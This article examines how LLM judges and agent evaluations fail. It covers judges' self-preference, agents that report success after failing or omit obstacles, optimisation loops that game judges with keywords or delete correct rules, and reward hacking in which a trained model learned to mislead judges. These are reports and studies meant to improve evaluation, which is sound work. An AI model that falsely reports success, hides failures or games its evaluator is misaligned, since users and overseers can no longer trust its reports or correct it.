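Neither study could establish how often a judge was right to prefer its own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual and programming questions, where code can check the answers. Eleven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders.

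Better models preferred their own answers more often, and this preference was mostly justified. Models that answered more accurately also tended to judge more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. When the largest Qwen model preferred its own answer in mathematics and only one answer was right, its own was right 97% of the time.

The same model did much worse when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, choosing its own in 86% of these cases in mathematics and 73% on factual questions. Both results are possible because the model was seldom wrong. For example, if a model is right in 95 of 100 pairs and votes for itself in 99, including all 95, then 96% of those votes are correct, even though it voted for four of its five wrong answers.

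At the invented company, a judge running on the assistant's model could therefore produce an average score close to the truth and still miss most of the failures that the nightly evaluation is meant to find.

### A control for hard questions

The 86% could still reflect hard questions. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. For each question a judge had answered wrongly, they found another model's wrong answer to it. They then measured the probability that the judge would vote for each wrong answer over the same right one:

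excess = P(vote for its own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

If judge C also votes for other models' wrong answers half the time, its excess is zero. It is a poor judge of hard questions, but it has no self-preference.

The researchers reran four earlier studies in this way, including the two that used news summaries and checkable answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control, and about half the experiments lost their statistical significance. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as summaries, "wrong" here means the one that other models had rated as worse. Individual judges varied widely:

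| Judge and task | Probability of voting for its own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points | 129 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points | 104 |

Some self-preference remains, mainly in larger models. It is strongest on factual questions, instruction following and truthfulness, and nearly vanishes in mathematics. The early result on news summaries holds up least well. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to vote for their own weaker summaries than for other models' weaker summaries, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they favour text they recognise.

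The familiarity explanation is harder to rule out. If other models' wrong answers are as familiar to the judge as its own, the control subtracts the effects of both familiarity and difficulty.

A low excess also doesn't make a judge safe to use. Qwen2.5-72B's figures imply that it gave other models' wrong answers about 34% of its vote. When judge and assistant share a model, the judge is weakest on the questions the assistant gets wrong. Their errors are correlated with or without self-preference, which is a problem even for a company that only wants to find bad answers.

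These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that the more capable ones did not show less self-preference.

The research group Epoch AI has seen something similar in the latest models, which it tests on work its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the group's standard for employees on any task. Models also preferred their own output to better human work. As with judge C's mistakes, there are two possible explanations. The models may favour their own work, or they may be unable to recognise better research whoever did it. Showing them equally weak work by other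 models would help to tell which.

### Agents that report success after failing

An agent's report on its own task is easier to check, because the database shows whether a refund was recorded. The airline agent that confirmed a $686 refund came from *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, in which Laksh Advani counted false successes in two benchmarks, τ²-bench (9,876 runs by eight models) and AppWorld (1,879 runs by four older models).

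| Setting | Failed runs counted | Share that were false successes |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 393 | 45% |
| τ²-bench, shop | 895 | 47% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 75.8% |

All four percentages are shares of failed runs. False successes made up about 10% of all runs in the airline and shop tasks and 0.4% in telecom.

The AppWorld figure also covers a narrower set of failures. Agents there end by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, and Advani counted only failed runs that ended with one of these. The count excludes two of the four agent designs because they always wrote "success" when they finished. In τ²-bench, 17% to 24% of the failures had unclear closing messages and stayed in the total. Excluding these failures would raise the shop figure from 47% to about 63%, much closer to AppWorld's.

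The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer in those tasks can also check the state of the system. If an agent wrongly announces success, the customer may reply that the problem remains. Advani presents this only as a hypothesis, since telecom was the only setting of this kind and had just 15 false successes.

The share of failures wrongly reported as successes varied even more between models than between settings. In τ²-bench, it was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. That model's reasoning typically included an explanation of why an action should have worked, but no check that it had. In AppWorld, the share was highest on the easiest tasks, at 88%, and was 70% on the hardest. On easy tasks, agents that wrongly reported success had also made fewer calls than those that reported failure.

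An agent can mislead its user without saying anything false if it leaves out what went wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. But the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions.

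Early testers also complained that GPT-6.2 stopped before finishing tasks (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI believes some of them had missed last-minute improvements.

### AUROC and the detection of false success

A team could have an LLM judge read each transcript and rate how likely the agent is to have failed. Studies usually measure the quality of such ratings with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows how many false successes a detector catches, and how many real successes it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging a run changes. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher failure rating than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half.

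Suppose three false successes get scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two real successes get 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a false success with a real one, and the false success scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6 ≈ 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect ones give 1.

Advani tested five judges on τ²-bench, each with five prompts. None scored above 0.65, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.64 without the agent's closing message. Giving three of the judges the full task specification, which the agent never had, made little difference.

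A much simpler detector did better. It counted words and word pairs in the transcript, weighted rare ones more heavily, and learned from labelled runs which ones were associated with false success. It reached 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data.

The labels came from phrases in the closing message, such as "has been processed", so the detector might have learned only to find those phrases. Advani tested this by removing the closing message. AUROC fell only from 0.93 to 0.92, though this was on an easier test, where the same tasks appeared in both training and testing.

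Every judge rated runs in which the agent wrongly claimed success as more complete than runs in which it admitted failure. Both kinds of run had failed, so a good judge should have rated them about equally. Confident wording swayed GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 by similar amounts, although the three come from different companies.

On AppWorld, a detector that used only the sequence of the agent's calls reached an AUROC of 0.95, while the best judge reached 0.54. These figures measure something different from the earlier result, because every run in the comparison had failed. A perfect judge would have rated them all the same and scored 0.5, so 0.54 is no evidence of poor judging. The detector learned to predict which failed agents would write "success", which a company can read in the database. The company would need to separate false successes from real ones, and the AppWorld test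 contained no real ones.

A reviewer's workload depends on how common false successes are, which AUROC does not take into account. In τ²-bench, the 10% of runs that the word-counting detector scored as most suspicious included 72% of the false successes, and half of those runs were false alarms. The best judge's top 10% included 13% of the false successes, with 42% false alarms.

The judge's lower rate of false alarms is misleading because nearly half the runs in its test were false successes, whereas the detector's figures imply a share of about 7%. At 7%, roughly nine in ten of the judge's flags would be false alarms. The detector's 72% is probably too favourable as well, because it is more consistent with the AUROC of 0.94 on the easier test than with the AUROC of 0.83.

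The detector takes about a millisecond per run, but it needs labelled examples from the company's own tasks. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on shop tasks, or the reverse, the best AUROC was 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, the AUROC recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83.

### Which remedies help

The most common advice is to use a judge from another model family. This prevents a judge from scoring its own outputs, and it may help when the two families fail on different questions. But families also share errors, such as the way their judges respond to confident wording.

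The benefit of using a judge from another model family also depends on how strongly judges favour their own. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) found that models rating stories only slightly favoured their own family. A model's trained character also affected the scores it gave to identical stories, so changing the judge can change the scores for reasons unrelated to self-preference.

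The agent benchmark *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a model from one family to check scores given by a model from another. A Qwen model scored the open-ended tasks, and simple rules flagged suspicious positive scores, such as credit for an empty output. Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed the flagged scores and overturned 143. In 86 of those cases, the agent had been stuck in a loop.

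Of the 143 scores, 124 belonged to models that the researchers ran on their own hardware, and 10 of those 12 models were from the Qwen family. The judge may have favoured models from its own family. The local models were also weaker and had less room for context, so they got stuck more often, which could explain the same pattern.

The audit also does not show that using a different model family made the difference. Claude received the complete run log, while the first judge had only a summary, and Claude had the narrower job of checking whether the evidence supported a score. A second Qwen model with the same log and instructions might have caught many of the same errors. The rules covered only scores that were too high, so the number that were too low is unknown.

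**A panel of judges** works well only if its members make different mistakes. If each of three judges is wrong with probability q, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

3q² − 2q³

If three judges each have a 30% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 22% of the time. If they always fail on the same transcripts, the vote is wrong 30% of the time, the same as a single judge. Voting can even increase errors on cases that fool most judges. If each judge independently has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 65% of the time.

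Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving a judge on a panel less weight when it scores text that is familiar to it, but they did not test this. The weighting would not correct for confident wording if such wording affects every judge's scores. A team can estimate how much combining judges would help on its own data by having each judge score the same labelled examples and counting how often they are wrong on the same ones.

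Hiding the author's name takes almost no effort, and the experiment with swapped labels shows why names should be removed. Removing them leaves the style of the text unchanged. Rewording the answers might change the style, but it can also alter their meaning. Roytburg and colleagues repeated an earlier test of disguised authorship on reading questions. With their control, two of the three judges had no excess preference for their own answers even before authorship was disguised.

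Having the judge **reason before its verdict** gave mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that judges that reasoned first voted less often for their own wrong answers, with the largest drop in models trained to reason at length. When Roytburg and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning with their control, the effect was inconsistent, and self-preference rose in some Qwen models. Both results could be true if reasoning makes a judge more accurate about all answers without removing its preference for its own.

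Checking the state of the system is the most direct remedy for false success, because it does not depend on how convincing the closing message is. In the catalogue experiment by Dip and colleagues, the judge became useful only once it received the results of such a check and could block answers.

A company has no known correct results for live requests, but it can still check what the agent reports having done. The invented company could require the assistant to include a claim number whenever it reports filing an expense claim. The harness would look up that number before the employee receives the message and send the task back if the expense system had no such claim. The harness should also compare the claim's amount and date with the employee's request, since a claim for the wrong amount would pass a check that only looked for a record.

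## What happens when a system is tuned against its own evaluator

A judge with a known weakness can still produce a useful average, but its errors do more damage when a team revises the system to raise the judge's score. Many teams automate these revisions. A language model called the optimiser proposes a new prompt, the system runs on a set of test cases, and the judge scores the outputs. The harness keeps the new prompt if it scores higher than the old one, and the loop repeats.

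Suppose an engineer at the invented company adds the correct €55 meal allowance to the assistant's instructions. The nightly judge compares answers with the retrieved chunk, which still says €45, so it marks the correct answer as wrong. If the company only measures, one score is slightly too low. If an optimiser is rewriting the instructions to raise that score, it will probably remove the correct figure. Every employee who asks about the allowance after that will get the wrong answer, even though the chart shows an improvement.

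### Ten small test suites

Wahi ran loops of this kind in production for several months in 2026 and recorded eleven ways in which the evaluation failed. One was the parser fallback that promoted an empty prompt. The ten test suites were small, and people supplied only some of the correct answers:

| Suites | Cases in each | Source of the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Seven on contract clauses and company policy | 9 to 19 | Human contract reviewers |
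| Two on commercial contracts | 47 and 100 | A written expectation for each case, with an LLM judge deciding whether the output met it |
| One on code quality | 54 | Senior engineers for 15 codebases, a model for the other 39 |

Wahi had tuned the labelling model until its ratings were, on average, within 0.3 points of the engineers' on a five-point scale. All the agents and judges came from one model family, and each result is from a single run. Repeating a run usually changed the result by at most one case, but in the smallest suite one case is worth 11 percentage points. Wahi noted these failures while working towards other goals, so the paper shows how they develop but gives little evidence of how often they occur.

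### How a wrong label removed correct rules

In the policy suites, code converted human reviewers' decisions into labels. That code's silent default, mentioned earlier, labelled some clauses compliant even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. It also labelled one agreement compliant even though the agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses.

The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses. The judge compared this with the label and recorded a false alarm. The optimiser treated the false alarm as a fault and deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. The agent stopped checking for something the law required, and its score improved.

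A more accurate judge would not have helped, because this one had applied the label it was given. Outside a loop, the silent default would have made the agent fail one case in one report, but here it removed a check from every contract the agent reviewed with that prompt. Anyone who compared the two versions of the prompt could at least see that the tax rules were gone. They could not have made that comparison if training had changed the model's weights in the same way.

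### Keywords in place of reasons

The optimiser followed an error in the labels in the tax case, but in another of Wahi's suites it exploited a weakness in the judge. The judge had to decide whether an agent's reason for flagging a clause matched the human reviewer's, and it gave too much weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding faulty clauses did not change.

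Wahi doesn't say how many cases these percentages cover. No single number of cases below 65 gives both, and the suites that scored explanations had at most 19 cases each, so the two rates must cover different sets of cases or combine several suites. The starting rate may have been too low, because Wahi describes the same kind of judge rejecting a valid explanation that lacked an expected phrase. The jump is good evidence that the score depended on vocabulary, but it doesn't show that 23.1% was the true rate.

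*MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for a related weakness, in which a judge gives high marks to empty assurances although the required content is missing.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such weaknesses deliberately. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to raise a judge's score, and added a bonus for answers with one of four features: particular words, self-praise, a certain format or a phrase of blessing. They tried each feature on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings, including both that rewarded particular words. On a separate instruction-following test, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a bonus and 27.3 after training with the bonus for particular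 words.

In the other two settings, the model never exploited the bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that the feature was too rare in the model's answers for training to reinforce it. A judge's error therefore does harm only if the optimiser can reach outputs that the error rewards.

Such errors can also occur outside the judge. On one of Wahi's suites, agents that could see stored answers scored 100%, compared with 68.1% in a clean run.

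### Six rounds of tuning the judge

Wahi also used a loop to improve the judge itself. The judge rated the 54 codebases, and each round changed its prompt:

| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Agreement | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original scoring guide | 25 | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 25 | 46.3% | 0.69 |
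| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for a second kind of leak | 23 | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Rewording the scoring guide did not raise agreement. The last change kept the guide's wording and only reversed the order of the output. A plausible explanation is that a model generates text from left to right, so a score written before the reasons cannot depend on them, and the reasons may merely justify the score.

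But 54 codebases are too few to establish that the new order caused the gain. Matches rose by five from round 5 to round 6. If only five ratings changed, all from wrong to right, a new order with no real effect would produce this result with probability (1/2)⁵ ≈ 3%. If eight improved and three got worse, the net gain would still be five, but chance alone would give a split at least that favourable 11% of the time. Wahi reports only the totals, so readers can't tell how many ratings changed in each direction.

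Round 5 was also the worst. The gain over the original prompt was three matches, and even in the most favourable case, chance alone would produce a gain that large with probability (1/2)³ = 12.5%. Trying five changes also made a lucky result more likely. The small sample weakens the negative finding too, since a new wording that truly helped by a few points could easily have lost a match or two.

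Other evidence supports the result. The mean absolute error also fell, and the gain is larger than the one-case variation Wahi saw between repeated runs. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that models judged more accurately when they reasoned before giving a verdict, scoring 84.5 against 75.6 on a multilingual test. Putting reasons first takes almost no effort, so it is worth trying even though the evidence is limited.

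Wahi tuned the judge's prompt on the 15 codebases that engineers had rated and reached 80% agreement, or 12 of 15. With the same prompt, agreement on all 54 codebases fell to 51.9%. If the judge still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, meaning that the prompt had adapted to the cases used for tuning. This is probably part of the explanation, but the 39 additional codebases were also rated by a model rather than engineers, and the judge might agree less with that model than with people. *PromptOps* (2026) found a similar specialisation when the cases changed over time. Retuned judges did better than an untuned prompt but typically did not recover their earlier performance.

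### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, illustrates it with five invented answers that a model generates with fixed probabilities:

| Answer | Share of drafts | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
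| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| D | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The judge is nearly right about 96% of the drafts and badly wrong about the rest. Now suppose the system generates several drafts and returns the one with the highest score. These numbers give the following averages:

| Drafts to choose from | Judge's score | True quality |
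|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With one draft, the judge's average score is almost exactly right, so an ordinary check of the judge would find little wrong. Choosing among eight drafts more than doubles the true quality, because C is then the most common result. With 1,000 drafts, the system nearly always returns E, a poor answer that it generates once in 200 drafts.

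If the judge had scored every answer 0.2 too high, the constant error would have done no harm, because the judge would still have ranked the answers correctly and more drafts could only have improved the result. Errors can cause harm when they raise the scores of some outputs relative to others and the optimiser can produce those outputs.

The evaluator can be user clicks rather than a language model. Pandey describes a ranking system that was meant to show people useful content and learned from their clicks. Clicks rose and the model's accuracy held steady, while retention and trust fell. The system had begun to favour sensational and repetitive items. People clicked on these items, and the next round of training reinforced the pattern. The problem took longer to discover because retention changes slowly and other teams tracked it.

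### Luck as a source of false progress

A loop can show false progress even when the evaluator is unbiased. Suppose four new prompts would each answer 60% of all possible questions correctly. On a test of 16 questions, each prompt's score has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the best of the four will score about 73% on average, although none is better than the others. With 256 questions, the best would average about 63%.

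*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect on tasks with known correct answers. Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, and the harness kept any rewrite that scored higher on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on 600 questions the loop had never used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The first rewrite often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting.

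Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not lead to better final prompts than keeping whichever prompt scored higher. Testing the first and last prompts on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Most of Wahi's suites had fewer than 20 cases, so the gains measured on them probably include a good deal of luck.

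### Training against a judge

Controlled training experiments can track the judge's score alongside an independent measure of quality over time. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. Each question had a weighted list of criteria, called a rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge marked as met. A panel of three stronger models graded the same answers but did not influence the training.

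One judge was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria before training. The scores it gave rose sharply during training, while the panel's levelled off. Among criteria that the judge newly marked as met, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers that training selects. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

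Even the stronger judge could not make up for an incomplete rubric. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric it preferred the original model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including certain content, and little was for avoiding errors or padding. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once and used models to do the grading.

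*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that quality can fall as well as level off. The researchers also trained against GPT-4o-mini, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers independently. On medical questions, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising to 72%. If either judge had only been too generous or too strict by a fixed amount, both scores would still have moved in the same direction.

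One remedy was to ignore a random part of the rubric at each step, so that no single criterion always earned a reward. On science questions, ignoring about half the criteria led to an independent score of 57.4% late in training, compared with 50.4% under ordinary training. The score still fell from its peak, by 16.4 points instead of 21.5.

A second judge may not reveal the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models against judges that had themselves been trained to imitate a stronger judge. When the training judges gave scores without reasoning, their scores for the models rose to nearly perfect while the stronger judge's scores fell. Larger training judges only delayed this, and a penalty for moving too far from the original model did not prevent it.

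When the training judges reasoned before scoring, the stronger judge's scores rose too. But the researchers read one trained model's outputs and found that it had learned to mislead judges instead of doing the tasks. Its outputs also received high marks from GPT-4.1, a judge not used in the training.

### When tuning to a judge works

Tuning against a judge can produce gains that carry over to new cases. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, tuned prompts on 300 questions from Swiss law exams and tested them on 2,541 others. Scores rose by 2.8 to 6.7 points in all eight combinations of four models and two judges. When the judge not used in tuning scored the answers, every tuned prompt still beat the original, by 1.0 to 12.1 points.

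Prompts tuned with the more lenient judge transferred better. The stricter judge's feedback had led to narrow instructions about particular cases. No person graded the answers, so a preference shared by both judges could explain part of the gain. The same caveat applies to *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), where prompts tuned with Llama 3.3 as judge still outscored a rival method's prompts when judges from other model families scored the same outputs.

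The judge must be able to identify the best of several answers to the same question, but the usual checks of agreement don't test this. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied 5,000 questions with four candidate answers each. The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Much of the overall agreement came from questions where all four answers were good or all four were bad. Choosing the answer the judge scored highest captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought.

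The judge also gave many answers identical scores. In a separate test with two answers per question, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61%. A team that plans to tune against a judge should therefore test it on competing answers to the same question.

The form of the feedback also matters. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) found that tuning improved results on 120 unseen tasks when the optimiser received a separate assessment of each quality. When it received one combined score, results on those tasks got worse. This is an average of only two runs. A possible reason is that a combined score does not show what was wrong with an answer.

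The reported gain should be measured on cases, and by a judge, that the loop has not used. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that a system will probably adapt to a judge's biases if the same judge is used both to guide the changes and to report the results. The same judge would have rewarded Wahi's keyword-filled explanations on new cases too, and a new judge would not reveal a prompt that had memorised its test cases if those cases stayed the same.

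Wahi's best evidence of a real gain comes from the suite of 100 contracts. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases used for tuning and by 10.5 on the 19 that Wahi had set aside. The gain on the held-out cases is encouraging, although it amounts to only two contracts.

A reviewer's approval of a proposed change is weaker evidence than a new test. In Wahi's loops, a language model reviewed each change before the harness applied it. Six of the approved changes lowered the pass rate, in one suite from 88.9% to 33.3%, and the harness reversed them because the scores fell. When the optimiser deleted the tax rules, the score rose, so there was no drop to trigger a reversal.

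## Rules and thresholds that fail on new kinds of data

A judge prompt tuned on a few cases, like Wahi's, may do worse on others, and hand-written rules have the same weakness. A retrieval system may split documents every 500 tokens and discard chunks with similarity scores below 0.75. An evaluation harness may look for an answer after the words "Final answer:", or pass a quotation that shares half its words with a reference. Engineers chose these settings, or kept a library's defaults, because they worked on the data at hand.

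*Evaluation of LLMs in retrieving food and nutritional context for RAG systems* (2026) describes how researchers chose one such cut-off, which their system needed because the number of relevant foods varied from query to query. They measured the distances between all the embeddings in their database and tried three cut-offs: the mean distance, and one standard deviation on either side of it. They kept the one that gave the best retrieval score. The procedure is sensible, but its result depends on how the embeddings of those foods are spread, and a database of medicines might need a different value.

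Domain shift is a difference between the data used to tune a rule and the data it is applied to in production. The code applies the rule to the new data in the same way, so it raises no error.

### Similarity cut-offs

Suppose the invented company chose its cut-off of 0.75 on HR policies, then added equipment manuals to the document store. In each row below, the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05:

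| Chunks | Average score | Accepted at 0.75 | Accepted at 0.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR policies, relevant | 0.83 | 95% | 100% |
| HR policies, irrelevant | 0.65 | 2% | 99% |
| Manuals, relevant | 0.62 | 0.5% | 95% |
| Manuals, irrelevant | 0.45 | 0% | 4% |

The embedding model separates relevant from irrelevant chunks about equally well in HR documents and manuals, but all the scores for manuals are lower. This could happen if technicians ask about a "grinding noise" and the manuals describe "bearing wear". With a cut-off of 0.75, the system rejects nearly everything in the manuals, and the assistant tells technicians that the company has no guidance. Lowering the cut-off to 0.54 would fix retrieval from the manuals but let in almost every irrelevant HR chunk.

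Changing the embedding model can disrupt a similarity threshold as much as changing the documents. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six common models on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A cosine cut-off of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one model and 84.5% with another, although the models ranked the pairs almost equally well.

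Tacheny then used pairs from one collection to fit a curve for each model that converts its cosines to the scale of the human ratings. On new pairs from the same collection, 79% to 86% of those with a converted score of at least 0.8 were similar, compared with 29% to 73% for raw cosines. But on two other collections, whose annotators had followed different instructions, the converted scores were too low for every model. For three of the six models, they were further from the human ratings than the raw cosines were.

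Moving a cut-off helps only if the score helps distinguish relevant results from irrelevant ones. In *The Magnitude Mirage*, Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026) tested 11 retrievers on 28 datasets to see whether the highest similarity score predicts that a search has found anything relevant. On ordinary questions, some retrievers reached an AUROC of about 0.75. On questions that require logical reasoning, all of them fell between 0.52 and 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. A document can match the topic of a question and still violate its conditions, as the old travel policy does. Measures of how the scores are spread, such as the gap between the first result and the last, did better on the logical questions, but reached only 0.59 to 0.65 for embedding-based retrievers.

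### Retrievers on unfamiliar text

The ranking can also get worse on unfamiliar text, and changing the cut-off can't fix a bad ranking. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) summarises the results of BEIR, a 2021 benchmark that tested ten retrieval designs on 18 datasets. Embedding-based retrievers beat BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, on data like their training data, but consistently did worse than BM25 on unfamiliar data.

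Newer embedding models can beat BM25 on specialised text, though sometimes only narrowly. On questions about financial regulation, BGE-M3 placed 71.1% of the relevant passages in its top ten and BM25 placed 67.8%, according to *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). A hybrid search using an embedding model that the researchers had adapted to regulatory text reached 77.4%.

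Adapting a model to one domain can make it worse in another. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings*, trained embedding models further on patents for assistive technology. In five of eight cases, this significantly worsened retrieval across technology classes in a separate patent collection. They also took 22 models with no extra training and tested how well they found the patents that a given patent cites. All 22 did 55% to 65% worse when the cited patent belonged to a different technology class. Part of that gap is probably unrelated to training, since patents from different fields share less vocabulary.

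Even within law, a model's ranking may not carry over from one benchmark to another. Kanon 2, an embedding model trained largely on legal documents, came first among 21 models in *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* (2025). In *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), which uses Canadian case law, it did slightly worse than the other models. The Canadian study also tested 46 combinations of search method, embedding model and chunk size. Larger chunks generally worked better, but this depended on the model and search method. Judgments develop an argument over several pages, so large chunks may suit them better than they would suit a list of short FAQ entries.

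Public test scores can be a poor guide to performance on new kinds of data, because models may have seen the test documents in training. *CustomIR* (Paull, 2025) reports that embedding models were nearly perfect on Wikipedia passages, probably for this reason, but placed only 54% to 57% of the relevant Enron emails in the top ten results. To address the problem, Hugging Face introduced the RTEB benchmark, which includes private datasets (InfoQ, 2025). MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* leaderboard has since temporarily removed the column of private results.

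### Extracting answers with a fixed pattern

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, gave 36 open-weight models 15 sets of questions and told them to finish with "Final answer:" and the answer. Code then searched each output for that pattern. How often it found nothing depended on both the model and the task:

| Model | School science (ARC-Easy) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
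|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 98.7% | 83.0% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.0% | 11.8% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0.0% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.0% | 7.4% |

An engineer who tested the pattern on OLMo-3 32B with school science would have found no fault. Llama-3 70B did well on both tasks, but in mathematics the code could not read more than 60% of its outputs. The unreadable outputs lowered the model's measured accuracy by 29 percentage points, so many of them contained correct answers.

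Answers that the code can't find can be counted as missing, but if the code finds an answer and wrongly decides that it differs from the reference, the harness records an ordinary wrong answer. Gemma-3 27B nearly always followed the format on reading questions, yet its measured accuracy was 28.7 points too low. Its answers were often wordier than the references. On multiple-choice questions, errors of this kind pushed Qwen-3 32B down about 18 places in the ranking of 36 models. The "true" accuracy here comes from another model's verdicts, which matched human judgments in 97.5% of 3,212 checks.

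LLM judges also have to produce output that code can read, and their reliability can vary with the language. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used eight models to judge code comments in five languages. Each judge had to return a list of errors and an overall rating as JSON. The small model gpt-oss-20b returned output that code couldn't read for more than 20% of prompts.

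In most settings, Qwen3-VL 235B almost always returned valid JSON. But when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, more than 60% of its replies in Polish and more than 80% in Dutch had empty fields. A harness that treats an empty error list as "no errors found" would give those comments full marks. Such replies were rare overall, so testing in only one language could easily miss them.

### Overlap thresholds

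In the contract suites, Wahi used a fixed overlap to check whether an agent had quoted the right passage. Let A be the set of tokens in the agent's quotation and B the set in the reference. The quotation passes if

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| ≥ 0.50

Suppose the reference is a clause of 40 different tokens, and the agent quotes only the 16 that state the obligation. The two texts share 16 of 40 distinct tokens, so the score is 16 / 40 = 0.40 and the quotation fails. Human reviewers also shorten long provisions this way, or join two parts with an ellipsis.

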